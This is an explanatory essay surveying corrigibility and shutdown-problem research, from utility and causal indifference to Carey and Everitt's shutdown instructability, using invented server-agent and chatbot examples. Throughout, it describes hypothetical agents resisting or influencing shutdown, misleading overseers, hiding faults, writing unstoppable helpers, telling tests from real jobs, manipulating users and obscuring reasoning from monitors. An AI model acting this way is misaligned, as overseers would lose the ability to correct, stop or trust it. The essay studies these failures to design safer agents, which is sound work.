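Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if its beliefs have a "grain of truth", which they do if, for example, the agent gives positive weight to the true universe. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose policy depends on its initial beliefs. Changing those beliefs to include the true universe can therefore change which universe is the true one. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem by defining an idealised predictor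 whose hypotheses include universes with agents that use the same predictor, and they prove that it exists.

When such agents play a repeated game with each other, they approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs and its observations closely match those beliefs. But the beliefs can be badly wrong about actions that the agent never takes. The server agent might believe that asking even once would be a sign that the overseer is about to revoke all its access. It would then never ask and never find out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs that make exactly that policy the agent's best response. More exploration could correct such beliefs, but the researchers warn that random exploration is often unsafe.

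### What is missing for human overseers

Neither paper gives a class of response rules that describes human overseers. The infra-Bayesian guarantee may fail if the overseer's response rule is not in the set. The convergence theorem for embedded agents requires their beliefs to cover the overseer's behaviour as well as their own. A related result limits the total error in the agents' predictions but not the timing of the errors, so an agent could still misjudge its overseer at the moment she tries to shut it down.

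The two approaches give guarantees about rewards and predictions, but neither kind of guarantee implies corrigibility. An agent that predicts its overseer well can use those predictions to help or manipulate her. The corrigibility transformation, a proposed way to remove an agent's incentive to interfere with its own shutdown, assumes that what happens next does not depend on the agent's goals. An overseer who tests agents to learn their goals violates that assumption.

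If the server agent can tell a simulator from a real job, it can also exploit the tests by asking in every test and skipping on every real job. The overseer would then always give it full access, and it would earn 15 points per job instead of the 10 it gets by always asking. This is the best policy if her decisions depend only on the tests, so a more capable planner is more likely to find it. To prevent this, the overseer would have to make her tests indistinguishable from real jobs, or base permissions on checks of real jobs as well.

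## An agent with no incentive to touch its shutdown button

An overseer whose tests may mislead her needs a way to stop the agent when something goes wrong. A shutdown button works only if the agent leaves alone both the button and her decision whether to press it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to design an agent that has no reason to interfere with either. They call an agent corrigible if it at least

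- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers;
- preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents, which must be corrigible too.

Most goals give an agent reasons to violate these criteria. A goal-directed agent ranks its options by how well they serve its current goal, and it usually achieves less of that goal if someone shuts it down or changes its goal. It may know that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, but that knowledge doesn't change the ranking.

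Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a benevolent goal doesn't remove an agent's incentive to interfere with its shutdown. Suppose an agent maximises the total welfare of a million people, three of whom can switch it off. Harming the population would defeat its goal, but deceiving those three would barely reduce total welfare. The argument applies to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no value in correction. An agent that is unsure what people want may have a reason to defer to them.

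Soares and colleagues object to penalizing an agent for deception, because the agent would then gain from finding a way to influence people that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They prefer a design that gives the agent no incentive to look for one. For an agent with a shutdown button, they ask for a utility function that makes the agent shut down if the button is pressed, gives it no incentive to prevent or cause the button being pressed, and lets it create only agents that also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

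### A payment that cancels the gain

In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent takes an action *a*, the overseer presses the button or doesn't, and the agent takes a final action. The utility function $U_N$ describes the agent's normal goal, and a second one, $U_S$, rewards shutting down.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent that maintains a company's servers earns 100 points if it works normally and nobody presses the button, and 10 points if it shuts down after a press. If the chance of a press is 30%, its expected score is 73. The agent could also mislead the overseer about a fault, which would lower the chance of a press to 5% but reduce its score for normal work to 95. Its expected score would then be 90.75, so it has an incentive to mislead her.

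A larger reward for shutting down gives the agent a reason to cause a press. If the reward is 150 points, the agent expects 115 from working normally. If it could raise the chance of a press to 90% by causing a fault, which would again take 5 points off its reward for working, it would expect 144.5. Soares and colleagues prove that a low enough reward for shutting down makes it worthwhile to prevent a press and a high enough one makes it worthwhile to cause one. They warn that in the second case, an agent that can't reach the button might do deliberate harm so that its programmers press it.

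Utility indifference, a technique developed by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, adds a payment after a press. Its size depends on the agent's first action:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a].$$

After a press, the agent expects its shutdown reward plus this payment, which add up to $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a]$. That is exactly what it expects without a press. If *p* is the chance of a press, its total expected utility is

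$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] + p\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a],$$

so *p* drops out. The agent still shuts down after a press, because the payment is the same whatever it does next and $U_S$ alone decides its final action.

With the original reward of 10, the payment is 90 if the server agent works normally, so it gets 100 points whether or not the button is pressed. If it misleads the overseer, the payment is 85 and it gets 95 points either way. Misleading her now only lowers its total by 5 points.

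### What the payment leaves out

The compensation that utility indifference gives the agent also removes its reasons to be ready for a shutdown. Suppose the server agent can save a point's worth of work by writing a helper program that ignores shutdown commands. If the overseer presses the button, the helper keeps running, and $U_S$ gives the agent −1,000. Without compensation, the agent would expect −229.3 points from this plan and reject it. With utility indifference, the compensation grows to 1,101 points to make up for the loss, so the agent gets 101 points whether or not the button is pressed, and it writes the helper. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up any utility, however little, to preserve its ability to shut down.

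The same reasoning applies to equipment the agent needs only during a shutdown, such as a backup power supply for stopping the servers safely. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch as an aim of this research, but the agent has no reason to use resources to preserve it.

The agent can even gain by arranging for a press. Soares and colleagues imagine that it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected utility given no press is then 10, so the agent builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the coin's odds.

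*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) adds that the agent has no incentive to make sure it receives the right instruction. If the overseer hasn't noticed a fault, the agent gains nothing by taking the time to tell her about it.

### Preparing for a press without influencing it

Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, closes some of these gaps. The agent imagines that someone from outside sets the button to "not pressed", and separately that someone sets it to "pressed", regardless of what the agent has done. It then picks the action with the highest total:

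$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no press});\, a] + \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{press});\, a].$$

The word "do" marks an intervention rather than something the agent observes. Both cases always count, so the agent prepares for a shutdown but gets no credit for making one more or less likely.

The table compares four actions of the server agent. In the last one, the agent saves one point's worth of work by skipping a status report that would have shown the overseer a fault.

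| Action | Points without a press | Points after a press | Chance of a press | Expected, no payment | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 100 | 10 | 30% | 73 | 100 | 110 |
| Misleads the overseer | 95 | 10 | 5% | 90.75 | 95 | 105 |
| Writes an unstoppable helper | 101 | −1,000 | 30% | −229.3 | 101 | −899 |
| Skips the status report | 101 | 10 | 5% | 96.45 | 101 | 111 |

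Under causal indifference, the agent no longer writes the helper, and it would spend resources to maintain the backup power supply. The arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails also becomes useless to the agent, because if an outsider keeps the button unpressed whatever the coin shows, the chance of heads is 50% with or without the arm. But the agent still has no reason to inform the overseer, and its best action is to skip the report.

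### Influence as a side effect

Skipping the report lowers the chance of a button press from 30% to 5%, just as misleading the overseer does. Neither kind of indifferent agent gains from that reduction. Both skip the report to save work, but the overseer still misses the fault. An agent with no incentive to influence its overseer can therefore still influence her as a side effect of doing something else, so a proof about the agent's incentives doesn't guarantee how she will behave.

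Carey and Everitt construct a case in which this makes both kinds of agent harmful. A human operator wants the agent to shut down half the time, and she asks for shutdown whenever she wants it unless the agent has manipulated her. Manipulating her directly raises the agent's task reward and may also stop her from asking for a shutdown she wants. Both kinds of agent manipulate her and then obey every instruction they receive. Her expected utility is −¼, so she would have been better off if the agent had shut down at the start.

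Their positive results for the two methods rule this out by assuming that the human will still ask for shutdown whenever she should, whatever policy the method selects. The result for utility indifference also requires that every instruction remain possible, that shutdown never be harmful on average, and that the agent be able to obey even after the first action that best serves its normal goal. The result for causal indifference adds only that some obedient policy exists and that shutting down is not harmful on average under the policy the method selects. Nobody can check the assumption about the human by examining the agent's utility function alone.

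This is also relevant to the ban on attempts to manipulate or deceive. Carey and Everitt note that "attempt" refers to the agent's intentions, and that behaviour is easier to test than intentions because testing it doesn't require access to the agent's internals. A behavioural test of the server agent would count the faults that the overseer missed, whatever the reason.

### A car factory in a non-hostile universe

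*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) adds a safety layer based on indifference to agents that act over many time steps, and proves that the layer works in "non-hostile universes". The main example is a simulated car factory. An agent with perfect foresight earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public decides to end petrol car production and presses a button, after which the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car. In any step, the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

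Without the safety layer, the agent lobbied for delay at every level of lobbying power above zero. When one lobbying action delayed the press by 1.5 steps or more, the public never pressed the button during the factory's 25 steps. With the layer, the agent never lobbied, and the public pressed the button after step six at every level Holtman tested. When the button is pressed, the layer gives the agent a reward equal to what it would have gone on to receive under the old rewards, minus what it can expect under the new ones.

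Because the agent is indifferent to the button, it plans as if no one will ever press it. In one run, it built a better petrol line in the last step before the press and never used it. It also wouldn't give up a single car to protect the equipment for building electric cars, which it would need later. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any state from which an agent with the new rewards could no longer earn a set minimum. With this penalty, the agent protects the equipment, and when it can build a second petrol line, it chooses one that it can stop. The penalty doesn't cover a line that makes only petrol engines, because the rewards count only finished cars. For such cases, Holtman expects that capable agents will try to keep control of the agents they build.

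The proofs show that the agent acts exactly like one with the normal rewards (including the penalty) before the press, and exactly like one with the new rewards afterwards. They hold under three conditions:

- The agent's chosen action always leaves its reward function intact.
- The rewards for an outcome don't depend on which of the reward functions the agent has.
- The world's response to an action doesn't depend on that either.

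An overseer who inspects the agent's goal and acts on what she finds would violate the last condition. Holtman gives a more complex version of the layer, with a proof that doesn't need this condition.

Two imaginary animals illustrate why the first condition is necessary. The Unstoppable Weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function, so no agent in its universe can be corrigible. The Bribal Cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if the agent deletes the reward that keeps it from lobbying. In the simulation, six cars were enough to make the agent do this and go back to lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function raised the necessary bribe to 5,006 cars. But if the penalty is too high, the agent may devote many resources to protecting itself against unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites, and an attacker can extort cars from it with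 a barely credible threat.

Excluding such universes makes it explicit which environments Holtman's guarantee applies to, so a developer knows what to check. The check is difficult because it has to cover everyone who might try to bribe the agent or tamper with its code.

Side effects remain a problem even within this class. The agent disabled or pressed the button when doing so happened to raise car production in that step by 1%. Holtman recommends making interference require substantial resources. For example, the agent could keep its normal goal only while signed permission messages arrive from a remote centre, and people would "press the button" by stopping the messages. To disable this button, the agent would have to steal or crack the signing key. The protection lasts as long as the agent would lose more than it gains by doing so.

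### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) changes the agent's goal instead of adding a reward after the button is pressed. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same were it certain that no update sent through designated channels would change that goal. Shutdown counts as an update.

The transformation first gives the agent a free option to refuse updates. For each action, the agent then predicts how well its original goal would do if it took that action and refused. It receives this predicted value as an immediate reward whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

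$$R_C(s, a, \text{choice}) = Q_G(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \delta\,[\text{choice} = \text{accept}].$$

Here $Q_G(s,a,\text{refuse})$ is the predicted value under the original goal *G* of taking action *a* in state *s* and refusing. The agent optimizes only its immediate reward, so it has no incentive to protect its goal to gain future rewards.

In Hudson's example, an agent must reach a target on a grid. The direct route crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, but a detour passes a button that disables such requests. The options compare as follows, using invented values and δ = 0.1.

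| Route | Original goal, refuse | Original goal, accept | New goal, refuse | New goal, accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Detour to disable requests | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.1 |

If a developer kept the original goal and only banned refusals, the agent would take the detour, because 9 is more than 5. Under the new goal, it takes the direct route and accepts any request.

When an agent loses nothing by refusing an update, any way of preventing the update that involves a loss is worse than refusing, so an agent with the original goal would resist only by refusing. The new goal keeps the options in the same order but gives more reward for accepting. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible whenever the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has. Until the first update request, the new goal also performs as well as the original one, as long as the same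 action has the same consequences whatever the agent's goal is.

Some ways of preventing updates may not reduce the agent's reward, and the transformation doesn't discourage those. Hudson therefore advises developers to make any disruption of the update channel reduce the reward at least slightly. An extension covers new agents the agent creates, but it assumes the developer can identify the actions that would create incorrigible ones.

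Hudson relies on the agent's original goal to give it a reason to keep the overseer informed and to make shutdown harmless. The server agent would therefore still skip its status report, because skipping earns 101 points, reporting earns 100, and the bonus is the same for both.

In Hudson's gridworld experiments, standard training led to incorrigible behaviour even in very simple environments, while the transformation was effective. Hudson also tested the idea on language models, but only through the prompt. The models became much less likely to obscure their written reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. This is encouraging for a prompt, but a model that follows such an instruction in a test may not have the corrigible goal that the theorem describes.

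### Whether an agent may ask for its own shutdown

The server agent may discover that its own software update is about to delete every backup. If it warns the overseer, she will probably press the button, and the agent will have caused its own shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for agents that shut down when the button is pressed, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. His second condition, read literally, forbids the agent from giving the warning in order to be stopped.

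In a June 2026 reply, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown requests because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. In Thorstad's version, the agent shuts down on request in stated circumstances *C*, doesn't try to prevent requests in those circumstances, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

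The ban addresses a real danger, since an agent that gains from being shut down may do harm to make that happen. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, considers the problem of such agents manipulating people "not so serious". An agent that wants to shut down and can reach its off button will press it, so if it gained a dangerous ability to escape control, it would shut itself down instead of doing harm. This works less well if the agent can't reach the button but can cause damage that makes someone else press it. A narrower ban could allow honest warnings and forbid deception and sabotage, but it would need a definition of manipulation, which Thorstad deliberately sets aside.

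Thornley and Thorstad also disagree about how hard the problem is. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press, and reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows from manipulating the button, not about having manipulated it. Thorstad replies that a shutdown request is evidence that something is wrong, and that an agent that respects people's preferences would care whether it had defied them. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that an agent warned by such a request would go on to cause a catastrophe.

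Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between histories of different lengths, so that it gains nothing by prolonging its own operation. Thorstad objects that this makes the agent less useful. In a grid where the agent can collect more coins by extending its run from two steps to five, an agent trained on this idea chooses the short run about half the time, however many coins the long run offers. Hudson objects that the idea "falls short of ensuring corrigibility", because such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain.

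Thorstad's circumstances *C* serve as an environment class. The version that Thorstad discusses most covers only circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. An agent could fully satisfy this version and still hide a fault in a company's servers. The overseer also can't always tell whether she is in such circumstances when she asks the agent to stop. To be sure of covering them, a developer would have to guarantee shutdown in a wider class of circumstances that people can recognise at the time, such as whenever an authorised operator asks for it.

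## A chatbot that can influence whether it is switched off

If a specification covers only an agent's incentives, or only its response to commands, the agent can still prevent its overseer from requesting a necessary shutdown, as the server agent did when it skipped its status report. Carey and Everitt therefore include the overseer's decision in the specification. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it shuts down on request, its overseer requests shutdown whenever she should, and shutting it down does no harm on average.

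The example is a chatbot whose developer trained it to keep people talking for as long as possible. The conversation is good for some users and bad for others. The chatbot may steer the conversation in ways that affect whether a user asks it to stop, and if she does ask, it may open a new window and continue.

### The order of events

Carey and Everitt draw the situation as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

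$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U.$$

The agent takes a first action $D_1$, which can affect the human's request H (H = 0 if she asks for shutdown). It then responds to the request with a second action $D_2$, which affects whether it shuts down (S = 0 if it does). S then affects the human's utility U. A policy counts as beneficial if her expected utility is at least 0, the neutral level.

The diagram separates the agent's response from the shutdown because an agent may be unable to stop. S is 0 only if the agent and all the agents it has created have shut down, so a server agent that wrote an unstoppable helper would not count as shut down even if it switched itself off. The human chooses her request by applying some rule to what she knows, and the rule doesn't have to be rational.

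In the chatbot's case, let L be 1 if the conversation is good for the user and 0 if it is bad for her, with equal probability. M is 1 if the chatbot manipulates her, and O is 1 if it carries on after her request. The other variables follow from these:

$$H = M \oplus L, \qquad S = O, \qquad U = S(2L-1).$$

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", so H is 1 if exactly one of M and L is 1. Without manipulation, H equals L, and the users who ask the chatbot to stop are exactly those for whom the conversation is bad. Manipulation reverses every request. A conversation that continues is worth 1 point to users who benefit from it and −1 to the others, and stopping is worth 0.

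### Obedience

An agent is obedient if it shuts down whenever the human asks it to:

$$P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1.$$

As before, "do" means that someone sets the request from outside.

A chatbot can be obedient and still harm its users by talking them out of asking it to stop. Suppose that, unlike the one above, it can persuade every user never to ask, and that a bad conversation loses the user 3 points while a good one still gains them 1. If it persuades everyone, its users lose 1 point on average, whereas they would gain half a point if it left them alone and obeyed. It is obedient in either case, because it would shut down if asked.

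Carey and Everitt also define a weaker condition, obedience "on distribution", which requires only that the agent never ignores a shutdown request that the human actually makes: P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0. The persuasive chatbot satisfies this condition because nobody ever asks it to shut down. It would do so even without a working shutdown function, and a log of its conversations would contain no disobedience. An engineer who sent a shutdown request herself would discover that the function was missing, but she would not detect the persuasion.

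Tests of language models often work like the engineer's request. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers told models clearly that shutdown takes precedence over their task. A Gemini model complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's older o3 and o4-mini models made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 samples. These experiments measured whether models obey a shutdown request, but not whether they would influence a user's decision to make one or whether stopping them would leave the user worse off.

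### Vigilance and caution

The human is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever continuing is expected to be worse for her than stopping:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid \mathrm{pa}] \ \Rightarrow\ H = 0.$$

Here pa stands for everything that directly influences her decision, such as what she has seen of the agent and what she values. $U_{S=0}$ is the utility she would get if the agent shut down. The expected values depend on the agent's actual policy, including its later actions, not on her beliefs about it. A user who trusts a deceptive chatbot may therefore fail to be vigilant even though she sees no need to stop it. The agent *ensures vigilance* if she is vigilant with probability 1.

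A vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary. Like Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem, the definition allows an agent to encourage such requests. A chatbot that frightens every user into switching it off would be useless, but it can still satisfy the definition.

Obedience and vigilance are still not enough, because an agent can change how much the human would lose by stopping it. Suppose the chatbot persuades a user to let it keep the only copy of her medication schedule. Its advice is bad, and continuing would leave her 4 points below the neutral level, but shutting it down would lose the schedule and leave her 10 points below. A vigilant user compares the two and doesn't ask for shutdown. The chatbot is obedient, since it would shut down if she asked, but she still ends up 4 points below neutral.

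Caution closes this loophole. An agent is cautious if the human's expected utility from shutting it down is not negative:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0.$$

The chatbot with the medication schedule fails the condition because shutting it down gives a utility of −10. It could meet the condition by giving the user a copy of the schedule. But the developer has to fix the neutral level before the agent acts. If the developer measured utility from the user's situation after she had come to depend on the chatbot, the result would still include the loss of the schedule but not the harm the chatbot had already done.

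### Why the three conditions are enough

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. The proof compares how well the human does under the policy with how well she would do if the agent always shut down.

Consider each situation pa in which she might have to decide. If continuing would be worse than stopping there, she asks for shutdown because she is vigilant, and the agent shuts down because it is obedient. Her expected utility is then exactly what shutdown gives. In every other situation, the policy gives her at least as much as shutdown would, since otherwise the situation would belong to the first case. Averaging over all situations gives

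$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \sum_{\mathrm{pa}} P(\mathrm{pa})\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid\mathrm{pa}] \ \ge\ \sum_{\mathrm{pa}} P(\mathrm{pa})\,\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}\mid\mathrm{pa}] = \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0.$$

The probabilities P(pa) are the same in both sums because the human decides before the agent responds, so shutting it down can't change what she knew. The last step uses caution, without which the proof shows only that the agent is no worse for her than shutting it down. That is also true of the chatbot with the medication schedule.

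The result concerns an average, so it can hide harm to individual users. Suppose shutdown would leave 10% of users 10 points below neutral, because they depend on the chatbot, and the rest 2 points above neutral, thanks to help they have already had. The average is 0.8, so the chatbot is cautious. A dependent user may still lose 4 points if the chatbot keeps running, and have no better option. To protect her, a developer would have to require that shutdown be harmless in every situation. The same proof then shows that the agent is beneficial in every situation too.

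The proof also requires the human to be vigilant with probability 1. If she fails to make a request she should make in a fraction ε of all interactions, and loses at most K points each time, the same steps guarantee only that her expected utility is at least −εK. For lapses in 1% of interactions and a worst loss of 50 points, this bound is −0.5. If a lapse could lead to a catastrophe, K would be so large that the bound would be useless.

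### Four chatbots compared

In the original example, a chatbot can manipulate the user or leave her alone, and then do what she asks or the opposite. All four policies are cautious, because shutdown is always worth 0.

| Chatbot | Users who benefit | Users better off stopping | Average utility | Obedient | Ensures vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone, obeys | continues, +1 | stops, 0 | ½ | yes | yes |
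| Manipulates, obeys | stops, 0 | continues, −1 | −½ | yes | no |
| Leaves her alone, does the opposite | stops, 0 | continues, −1 | −½ | no | yes |
| Manipulates, does the opposite | continues, +1 | stops, 0 | ½ | no | yes |

Only the first chatbot is shutdown instructable. The second obeys every request, but its manipulation makes the wrong users ask it to stop. The last one reverses every request and then does the opposite of the reversed request, so it stops exactly when stopping is better. It counts as ensuring vigilance because no user is ever in a situation where continuing would be worse for her, so none has a reason to ask it to stop. Its users do as well as the first chatbot's, but they have no control over it.

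*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that net benefit and responsiveness to human control are logically independent in general. In the table, for example, the second chatbot responds to its users but harms them, while the last one benefits them but never does what they ask. Shutdown instructability implies benefit only because vigilance and caution already refer to what is good for the human.

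### Shutting down without being asked

An agent could work out for itself when to stop instead of relying on the human's requests. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down with certainty in every situation where continuing would be worse than stopping, whether or not anyone asks. If the policy is also cautious, it is beneficial, by almost the same proof. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but some shutdown aligned policies are not shutdown instructable. One example is the chatbot that manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they ask, which is shutdown aligned because it infers their true interests from their reversed requests.

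That inference works only if the chatbot knows exactly how manipulation affects the user. If she is immune to it, she asks to stop whenever the conversation is bad for her. A chatbot that does the opposite of what she asks then continues the bad conversations and ends the good ones, so its average falls from ½ to −½. A chatbot that leaves her alone and obeys averages ½ whether or not she is immune.

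Carey and Everitt show a similar failure in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to maximise the utility of a person whose preferences it has to learn. In their example, the person wants one of three options, and manipulation distorts what she says she wants in one of two ways. The agent gains a little by manipulating her, so it does, then corrects for the distortion it expects. Her expected utility is above ⅔ if it expects the right distortion and −⅔ if it expects the wrong one. An agent that doesn't manipulate her and does what she says gives her ⅔ in both cases.

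An agent can also disobey without manipulating anyone. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work showing that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. If the agent knows something the human doesn't, it may conclude that her request to shut down is a mistake. A shutdown aligned agent may ignore such a request, while an obedient one has to stop and can explain the mistake only beforehand.

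There are conditions under which the two properties nearly coincide. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown aligned policy ensures vigilance and obeys on distribution if four things are true:

- It doesn't shut down in every case.
- Its own decision reliably determines whether it shuts down.
- It is cautious.
- Whenever the human might have failed to ask or might be asking for shutdown, the agent can't rule out that shutdown is better for her.

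The manipulative chatbot doesn't satisfy the last condition, because once it hears the reversed request, it knows for certain whether the user would be better off stopping. Uncertainty about a person's values can therefore give an agent a reason to listen to her, but the agent loses that reason as soon as it is certain, even if it is wrong.

### A user who changes her mind

The manipulative chatbot serves its users well only as long as it is right about what they want. Alexander Turner proposed a test for this problem, called *non-obstruction*. An agent passes if people whose values changed, and who acted on the new ones, would still be no worse off than if they had shut it down. Carey and Everitt express each change as a new utility function and a new rule for making requests. A policy is non-obstructive with respect to a list of such changes if, after every change on the list, the human's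 expected utility is at least as high as it would be with shutdown.

Suppose the chatbot's users start to care only about being obeyed. They gain a point when it does what they ask and lose a point when it doesn't. They now lose 1 point every time with the chatbot that does the opposite of what they ask. Always shutting down would give them 0 on average, since it matches half of their requests. The chatbot is therefore obstructive, although it was shutdown aligned and beneficial before the change.

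Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that preserve vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human is still vigilant after it wherever she was vigilant before. To show that a non-obstructive policy must be obedient and ensure vigilance, they take a policy that sometimes disobeys or leaves the human non-vigilant, and construct a human who suffers an arbitrarily large loss in exactly those cases. This explains why they require obedience and vigilance with probability 1. The theorem doesn't require caution, so an agent that has made itself indispensable can still be non-obstructive.

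The theorem already covers a class of people, but whether a change preserves vigilance depends on the agent's policy. A user who starts to enjoy flattery may stay vigilant with a plain-spoken chatbot but not with one that flatters her. A verifier therefore can't list the permitted changes before knowing the policy, and has to show separately that a given change leaves the user vigilant.

### What the definition still permits

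Shutdown instructability doesn't rule out all manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates a human into giving it more computing power. If the benefit outweighs the harm, a vigilant human doesn't have to ask it to stop. She can only let the agent continue or shut it down, so she can't tell it to keep curing cancer but stop manipulating her. The agent may also influence her mood, her preferences or her instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as continuing is still better for her than stopping.

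Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use threats or deception, or withhold information, to avoid shutdown. This seems too strong, because vigilance depends on the information the human has. Suppose a server agent has a fault on 10% of its jobs. The overseer loses 5 points if she lets it continue on a faulty job and gains 1 point if she lets it continue on any other. If the agent hides its faults, she gains an average of 0.4 points per job by letting it continue, so she can be vigilant without ever asking it to stop. If it reported them, she would stop the faulty jobs and gain an average of 0.9 points per job. The agent that hides its faults therefore meets all three conditions and avoids every shutdown that reporting them would have caused. If it hid faults on 20% of its jobs, letting it continue would lose her an average of 0.2 points per job, and a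 vigilant overseer would have to stop it every time.

The running example also assumes that the chatbot can change what users ask for but not what is good for them. If it could instead turn every user into someone who values the conversation, all users would continue and gain 1 point by their new values, twice the average under the chatbot that leaves them alone. By those values, the chatbot would also be obedient, vigilant users would have no reason to ask for shutdown, and shutdown would still be worth 0. By their original values, half the users would lose a point and would fail to be vigilant because they don't ask for shutdown. The definition doesn't specify which values to use, so a developer has to choose before testing an agent that can influence users' values.

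Another drawback is that the human has to supervise the agent constantly. If she sees little, she can be vigilant only by asking for shutdown more often, for example by switching the agent off every evening if she can't be sure that it will do more good than harm overnight. *The Oversight Game* addresses the related problem of when to use limited human oversight. Using oversight selectively makes supervision more practical, but vigilance then also depends on choosing the right cases to oversee.

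### From one user to a class of users

Since vigilance depends on how a person reacts, Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable only "relative to a particular human and interaction". A developer who releases a chatbot to the public would need a wider claim:

> For every human *h* in class $\mathcal{H}$, the agent's policy is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious when it interacts with *h*.

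To specify the class, the developer has to describe what each person can see, what she values, and how her requests depend on what she sees and what the agent has done to her. Obedience requires the least of this description, because the test sets her request directly, however she would have decided to make one. Caution depends on her values and how much she relies on the agent, while vigilance depends on the whole description.

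If the class is too wide, only a useless chatbot can satisfy the claim. Suppose the class includes people who never ask for shutdown. For them, vigilance holds only if continuing is never worse than stopping, so the chatbot has to judge this without their help. If the conversation benefits some of them and harms others, and the chatbot can't tell them apart, the only policy that works for all of them is to always shut down.

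A class made up only of people from a short trial may be too narrow, since it leaves out anyone whose habits have changed after months of talking to the chatbot. To include them, the developer would need evidence of how much the agent's conduct can reduce the chance that someone asks when she should. Like the response bound for pedestrians, this limit would be hard to establish for an agent that can persuade people.

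A class can be useful even without a precise model of persuasion. Suppose it includes both users who reverse their requests when manipulated and users who are immune to manipulation. A chatbot that leaves users alone and obeys earns ½ with both kinds. One that manipulates them and does the opposite earns −½ with the immune users, so a guarantee over the whole class rules it out. The developer needs to know only that neither kind of user changes her request when the chatbot leaves her alone. With a real chatbot, it would be much harder to say which conversations leave a user alone, because any answer can affect whether she wants to continue.

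### An algorithm that needs the user's values

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that builds the three conditions in as constraints. It chooses the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(C=0)=1,\quad P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1,\quad \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]\ge 0,$$

where R is the reward for the agent's task and C is 0 when the human is vigilant. If any policy meets the constraints, the algorithm returns one that is shutdown instructable. Suppose the persuasive chatbot gets 1 point of reward for each conversation that continues. By talking everyone out of asking, it would earn 1 point per conversation, against ½ if it left users alone. The vigilance constraint excludes the persuasion because some users no longer ask when they should. A policy that does nothing and then shuts down meets all three constraints if this leaves the human at the neutral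 level or above, so the algorithm will often have a safe but useless option to fall back on.

Unlike the results for indifference methods, this result doesn't assume that the human will stay vigilant. But the constraints on vigilance and caution contain her true utility function U and an accurate model of how she behaves. A developer who knew U could have the agent maximise it, and the agent would need instructions much less. Corrigibility was supposed to protect people from mistakes in the agent's goal, so Carey and Everitt accept that an algorithm with the correct goal as an input isn't a satisfactory solution.

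Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that don't require full knowledge of a person's values. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, developers could train the agent to explain its consequences, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could help detect lies. To encourage caution, developers could reward actions whose effects are small or reversible. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1.

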